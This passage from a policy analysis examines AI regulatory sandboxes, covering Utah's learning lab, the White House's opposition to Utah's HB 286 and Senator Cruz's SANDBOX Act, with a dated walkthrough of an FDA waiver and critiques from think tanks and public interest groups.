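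This resolves much of the tension. Doctronic needed relief from Utah's rules on medical practice, which have nothing to do with how anyone trains a model, and Utah could keep relaxing such rules under the framework. It is less clear whether the state could add rules based on what the learning lab finds. The lab's main product so far is HB 452, which protects consumers but was written specifically for mental health chatbots, so it isn't a general law that also covers AI. Whether it survived would depend on how Congress defined an undue burden. If Utah could act on the lab's findings only by removing rules, the lab would lose much of its purpose.

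Kevin Frazier makes the stronger claim that state sandboxes need preemption to work. Frazier is a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law and, according to Deseret News, a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute, so his support comes from within Chilson's circle. In The Regulatory Review's *How Congress Can Rescue AI Innovation from a 50-State Maze*, he argues that technology companies often follow the most onerous state's law everywhere. A developer that has already restricted its model to satisfy California or New York gains little from freedom in Utah. He suggests that Congress either protect developers that join a federal sandbox or a qualifying state one, or temporarily suspend certain state laws.

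His argument is plausible for rules on training, because no company can afford to train a frontier model twice to suit two states. But Utah's record gives it little support. The health companies with agreements there needed relief from Utah rules, which the state could grant by itself. Doctronic could renew prescriptions for patients in Utah regardless of what California required of model developers. If Congress wanted to help companies like these, relief from federal health rules would do more than preemption.

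### The White House and HB 286

The dispute over HB 286, a 2026 Utah bill, shows how the division between development and use affects a state that wants to add a rule. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, sponsored the bill, which would have required developers of frontier models to publish public safety and child protection plans and summaries of their risk assessments, according to the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). It would also have protected whistleblowers. A committee of the Utah House of Representatives (2026) backed it 8–0 on 27 January.

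On 12 February the White House sent a one-sentence memo to Kirk Cullimore, the state Senate's majority leader. *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda, without giving a reason. KUER (2026) reported that Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, said the White House had raised national security concerns but did not explain them when asked. In NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026), Fiefia said the bill never reached a vote because of the memo. The memo may not have been the only cause, since Cullimore, who was behind the law that created Utah's AI office, had already said in January that the bill needed work so that it would not dictate how companies develop their models.

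The framework, published a month later, supplies the argument missing from the memo, which is that HB 286 was aimed at developers and states should leave AI development to the federal government. But the bill would mainly have required developers to disclose what they were doing. PYMNTS noted that it resembled New York's RAISE Act, so a company preparing documents for New York could probably have reused much of them in Utah. That is a far smaller burden than training a model to meet two standards. The White House also proposed no equivalent federal requirement in the framework. It asked only that national security agencies be able to understand frontier models and plan for the risks, partly by consulting developers.

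More than 50 Republican state legislators from 22 states objected to the pressure on Utah and other states and asked President Trump on 3 March to ease it, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They had a point, given Chilson's argument that governments should gather evidence before they legislate. Published risk assessments provide evidence about the developers least likely to enter a sandbox.

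### Kennedy's proposal

Mike Kennedy, a Republican US representative from Utah, hoped the state's approach could break the deadlock over the framework. After meeting with Governor Cox and legislative leaders on 2 April 2026, he told Deseret News that the administration "might just lift the template that already is working" and put it into federal law. A federal version of the learning lab would give companies some certainty and recommend protections for consumers. Cullimore said companies drawn to Utah by the Doctronic agreement had been asking for the same thing.

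Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, thought a federal sandbox could be a compromise, but warned against replacing state laws with something much weaker. The same concern makes it harder for Kennedy's idea to break the deadlock. The Democrats holding out against the framework complained that it did too little to hold AI companies accountable, and a lab that can only recommend protections provides none until Congress acts on its advice.

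In April, Chris Koopman, the Abundance Institute's chief executive, said that nobody had begun drafting legislation for the framework and that he expected work to progress over the summer. He hoped the final version would include Utah's approach. Congress already had one sandbox bill to work from, Cruz's SANDBOX Act, which Koopman called "definitely a Utah model".

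## Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the SANDBOX Act (S. 2750) on 10 September 2025. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* presents it as the first step in a wider plan for AI legislation. The director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would have a year from enactment to set up a federal sandbox, which would run for 12 years. Companies would apply through the sandbox to have federal rules waived or modified.

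The bill does not preempt state law. OSTP would share information with state sandboxes and accept joint applications, so a company like Doctronic could seek state and federal relief together.

### What a company could ask for

Under the text in AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), applicants must be subject to federal jurisdiction and have a business in the United States, or plan to set one up within 180 days of signing an agreement. They must disclose any criminal convictions among their senior managers, describe the product, and name each rule they want relaxed, why, and for how long. They must also list the foreseeable risks, explain how they will reduce them, and argue that the benefits outweigh the remaining risks.

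Under the act, an applicant can cite jobs, economic opportunities, progress in AI or the efficiency of its own business instead of benefits to consumers. Utah requires substantial consumer benefits, while the federal test would let an agency weigh a company's savings against a risk to its customers.

The bill defines the risks narrowly. A health and safety risk must be "likely to cause" injury, death or a substantial effect on someone's health, and economic damage means tangible, physical harm to a consumer's property or assets. A small chance of a very large accident might not count. A wrongly refused loan might not count either, unless the refusal amounted to an unfair or deceptive practice. Agencies could read the definitions more broadly, but an applicant would have grounds to object.

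Under the bill, a company can seek relief from agency rules and guidance, including rules that Congress expressly ordered an agency to write, but not from statutes themselves. The bill therefore supplies some of the legal authority that Chilson and Smith's plan lacks, but waiving a rule achieves little if a statute imposes the same requirement.

### One application, with dates

Suppose a company sells software that reads chest X-rays and wants to update it every month. A Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule requires a new review after each significant change. Assume the requirement comes only from that rule, and that OSTP receives a complete application on 2 January 2029.

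OSTP must send the application to the FDA by 16 January. The FDA then has 90 days, until 16 April, to approve or refuse it, and can request one 30-day extension. It must seek advice from the private sector and technical experts. If it refuses, it must explain in writing how the waiver could cause harm, how likely that is, and why partial approval or a revised application would not solve the problem. If better safeguards would lead the FDA to approve the waiver, the company gets 60 days to revise the application, and the FDA then has up to 60 days to review it again.

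If the FDA misses its deadline, the director must presume that it does not object and may proceed. The consumer group Public Citizen calls this an automatic waiver, which slightly overstates it, because the director can still decline and the company still needs a signed agreement. But an overworked agency could lose its chance to object to a risky product by responding too late.

Now suppose the FDA refuses on 16 April, fearing that a bad update could make the software miss tumours, and the company appeals on 30 April. The director has until 29 June to decide whether the appeal "sufficiently addresses" the FDA's concerns, and can approve the waiver over the FDA's objection. The bill does not require the director to consult a doctor first. The director's ruling on an appeal is not among the decisions the bill lists as final for court review, so anyone challenging it would have to rely on general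 administrative law.

Even after a successful appeal, the waiver still takes effect only when the company signs an agreement with both the director and the head of the agency. The bill has no provision for an agency head, such as the FDA commissioner, who refuses to sign. A president who wanted the waiver could probably replace the commissioner, so a refusal might delay it rather than stop it.

If everyone signs on 1 August 2029, the waiver lasts until 1 August 2031. The company reports to OSTP after 40 days, shortly after the halfway point, and 30 days before the end. Its reports must cover adverse incidents and any "previously unanticipated risks", the information Chilson hopes to get from supervised use. If the software harms a patient, the company must notify OSTP and the FDA within 72 hours of the incident. That deadline suits a sudden failure better than a missed tumour, which might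 not be discovered for months.

While the company keeps to its agreement, the FDA cannot penalise it for breaking the waived rule. All other rules still apply. Patients keep any existing right to sue for actual damages or an equitable remedy, such as a court order to stop a practice, although they may find it harder to prove the company was careless if they cannot cite the waived rule. The company must also warn consumers on a public website that the product is being tested and may not work as intended, but a patient whose hospital bought the software is unlikely to see the warning.

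The company can ask for four renewals of two years each, which would extend the waiver to August 2039. The director must grant each one unless circumstances have materially changed or the company has failed to correct a breach of its agreement. The FDA has no vote on renewals, and the company never has to show that patients did as well as they would have under the old rule. The bill also doesn't give the director an express power to revoke a waiver because a product has proved dangerous. Revocation requires a breach of the agreement, so the FDA would need to write safety limits into the agreement at the start.

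### From waivers to repeal

Soon after 1 May each year, the director would send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal because companies had operated safely without them. Congress would have 60 legislative days to pass a joint resolution covering some or all of the list. The House would debate it for two hours. Senators could not filibuster the motion to take it up, but the bill does not limit Senate debate on the resolution itself.

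This is a more definite route to permanent reform than Utah has, but the reforms could rest on thin evidence. The director can also list a rule for repeal "for any reason", with a brief rationale, even if no trial has tested the effects of waiving it. Chilson argues for learning from experience before writing rules, and that argument applies equally to repealing them.

The fast procedure also favours removing rules. OSTP must report to Congress each year on any harm the programme has caused the public, but a new rule to prevent that harm would have to go through the ordinary process. Utah's learning lab led to a new law on mental health chatbots, but the SANDBOX Act has no comparable process for creating new rules.

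### The Abundance Institute's endorsement

The Abundance Institute backed the bill on its release, saying in the Senate Commerce Committee's *WTAS* that the bill "flips the burden onto regulators and creates real pathways for permanent reforms". The point about the burden is largely right. A company has to make its case first, but the agency must then answer on time, justify a refusal in detail and risk being overruled. That is reasonable for unnecessary paperwork but harder to defend for medical products, where the maker normally has to satisfy the regulator before patients are exposed.

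The endorsement is unsigned, and no statement on the bill from Chilson himself was found, so the wording can't be attributed to him. Neither the endorsement nor Cruz's announcement mentions him, so neither is evidence that he helped draft the bill.

In KSL's *Rep. Kennedy*, Koopman called the bill "a Utah model" and said, more mildly, that it reflects the sandbox perspective Utah has brought to AI. The Reason Foundation's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes federal regulatory sandbox to encourage AI innovation, development* also describes the bill as taking Utah's approach to the federal level. Cruz's announcement credits Utah for its 2020 legal services sandbox and its 2021 sandbox for all industries, but not for the 2024 AI Policy Act.

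The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* has 25 names, including Meta, Microsoft, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Coalition for Health AI. Their enthusiasm varies. Microsoft said only that it appreciated Cruz's leadership and looked forward to working on the bill. Americans for Tax Reform was most interested in repealing rules and hoped to "make a list of every dumb rule standing in the way".

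### How the three designs differ

| | Utah's programme | Chilson and Smith's plan | SANDBOX Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Utah's AI office and the head of the responsible agency | The agencies, with the sandbox's staff helping to negotiate | Each agency for its own rules, then the OSTP director on appeal |
| If an agency objects | No agreement | Not specified | The director can overrule it |
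| How long relief lasts | Up to 12 months, with two extensions and a three-year limit | A limited time, with no maximum given | Two years, with four renewals and a ten-year limit |
| How lessons become law | The office recommends changes, including new protections | Staff recommend changes, including ways to fill gaps in protection | The director sends Congress a yearly list of rules to amend or repeal |

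The biggest difference is that Cruz would take away the veto that agencies have in Utah. Chilson and Smith's plan could work either way.

The bill also moves further from learning as a goal. Its stated purpose is to encourage AI development, economic opportunity, jobs and innovation, and does not include finding out which rules work. Companies would still have to report what happened, so regulators could learn a good deal, but the director could achieve the programme's stated purpose without anyone learning much.

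### Deregulation and White House power

Nicole Alvarez and Adam Conner make the broadest charge in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, which the Center for American Progress published in September 2026. They argue that the bill would create an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation under the guise of promoting innovation.

The bill's definitions give them some support. An AI product is anything that uses or contains AI, even in part, and a company can also seek relief for a business model or production method that uses some AI. A chemical plant that schedules its maintenance with AI could therefore ask for a waiver from a pollution rule. It would have to explain why it needed one, and the environmental regulator could refuse, but the bill sets no clear test for whether the rule obstructs the AI. Damage to a river would count as a risk only if it was likely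 to harm people or a consumer's property. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Joint Letter to Congress Opposing the SANDBOX Act (S. 2750)*, which dozens of public interest groups signed in December 2025, raises environmental harm as well as safety and financial risks.

White reports in *US senator aims to advance US AI leadership with sandbox* that Cruz replied that a sandbox gives nobody a free pass and that existing law still applies. Existing law does apply unless a company has had it waived, but this doesn't answer the critics, who object to how many rules a company could have waived.

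Public Citizen objects most strongly to the director's power to overrule agencies, and the bill's text is worse on this point than its summary suggests. The director can help companies complete their applications, rule on their appeals, decide on renewals and draw up the repeal list. The director can also apply for a waiver directly if it would advance AI in the United States. If an agency refuses a waiver, the director writes a statement answering the agency's concerns and then decides whether that statement is good enough. Chilson and Smith wanted an advocate who would also supervise, and Cruz's bill would have that official act as judge too.

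One advantage of the director's own applications is that once a waiver is granted, OSTP must publish it, and any company that accepts its conditions can apply to use it. That is fairer than a waiver for a single company, and close to the waivers for whole groups of companies that the Foundation for American Innovation suggested for Utah. Congress could keep this feature and let agencies make the final decision.

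### Privilege for chosen companies

Some free-market groups that support sandboxes have also criticised the bill, mainly because it could favour some companies over their competitors. *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (Nabil, 2025), published by the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, proposes five reforms. Under these reforms, Congress would make regulatory learning the statutory purpose and create separate sandboxes for different sectors, run by the regulators who know them. It would limit waivers to rules that materially impede a trial, and to one or two years with a little flexibility. Regulators would publish clear rules for choosing participants and use what they learn to change the rules for every similar company.

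The last proposal matters most. If the X-ray company is the only one allowed to update its software freely, it has an advantage over its rivals and little reason to want the rule repealed for everyone. Ten years is long enough for that advantage to determine which companies survive. Nabil gives the maximum as twelve years, which is the length of the programme rather than of a waiver, but the objection still holds at ten. The Writers Guild of America (2025) also argues in a letter that a decade is far longer than any pilot could need.

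Nabil is less persuasive in saying that the bill has no meaningful way to turn findings into reform, because the yearly list provides one and any agency could use trial results to revise its own rules. Nabil argues more convincingly that Congress acts too slowly and politically for the list to be the main route to reform. An agency that has watched a trial could start changing its rule immediately, and the bill should probably require it to consider doing so.

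From the left, James Goodwin of the Center for Progressive Reform raises a similar worry in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0*, arguing that exemptions for individual businesses invite presidents to hand out political favours. A president who dislikes a rule can already press an agency to change it, but the agency must usually do so in public and for everyone. A waiver benefits one company, which then needs the White House's goodwill to keep it.

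The Cato Institute's *AI sandbox*, the most balanced assessment, supports a federal sandbox and praises the bill for covering all agencies and kinds of AI. It cites a 2020 World Bank study in which half of the agencies running sandboxes said they had revised regulations because of them. This is better evidence for Chilson's view than the fundraising figures from Britain, although it comes from regulators describing their own programmes.

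Cato also argues that a standing sandbox would let government relax rules quickly in a crisis, as the FDA did when it authorised Covid-19 vaccines for emergency use. The example supports flexibility more than it supports this bill, because the FDA made those decisions itself.

Cato shares the concern about favoured companies and adds that waivers are largely uncapped, so a president could use them to get around Congress. If the benefits became large enough, companies might have to join to stay competitive, making supervision effectively mandatory. The bill also provides no money for OSTP or the agencies, which makes the 90-day deadline more dangerous because an agency without staff to review applications is more likely to miss it. Cato suggests funding the programme, limiting the scope and length of waivers, and creating a veto over approvals and refusals.

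### Prospects in the new Congress

The bill has made little visible progress. AIP's *Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation (SANDBOX) Act* (2025) lists no cosponsors and no action after its introduction, although Cruz chairs the committee that received it. There was no sign of a committee vote by early December 2026. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said he was working on a House companion, according to Akin Gump's *Chair Cruz Introduces "Sandbox" Bill/AI Framework* (2025), but none seems to have followed.

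Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, introduced a related bill in March 2026. Congress.wiki's *PIONEER Act* (2026) describes a sandbox run by the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, with agency reviews and appeals much like those in Cruz's bill. That office knows more about regulation than OSTP does. But Lee's bill would limit court challenges to whether agencies had followed the Act, so someone who objected only that a waiver was unsafe would have little recourse.

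Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, as the law firm WilmerHale explains in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), and Cruz will lose the committee chair. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's top Democrat, will probably succeed him. In October, Cantwell released principles for AI legislation that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

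Testing and sandboxes can work together, since a regulator could ask for test results before relaxing a rule. But a Democratic Congress is very unlikely to let President Trump's science adviser overrule the FDA. A federal sandbox is more likely to pass as part of a bargain over preemption. Democrats would probably insist that agencies keep their veto and that waivers last closer to Utah's three years than to Cruz's ten.
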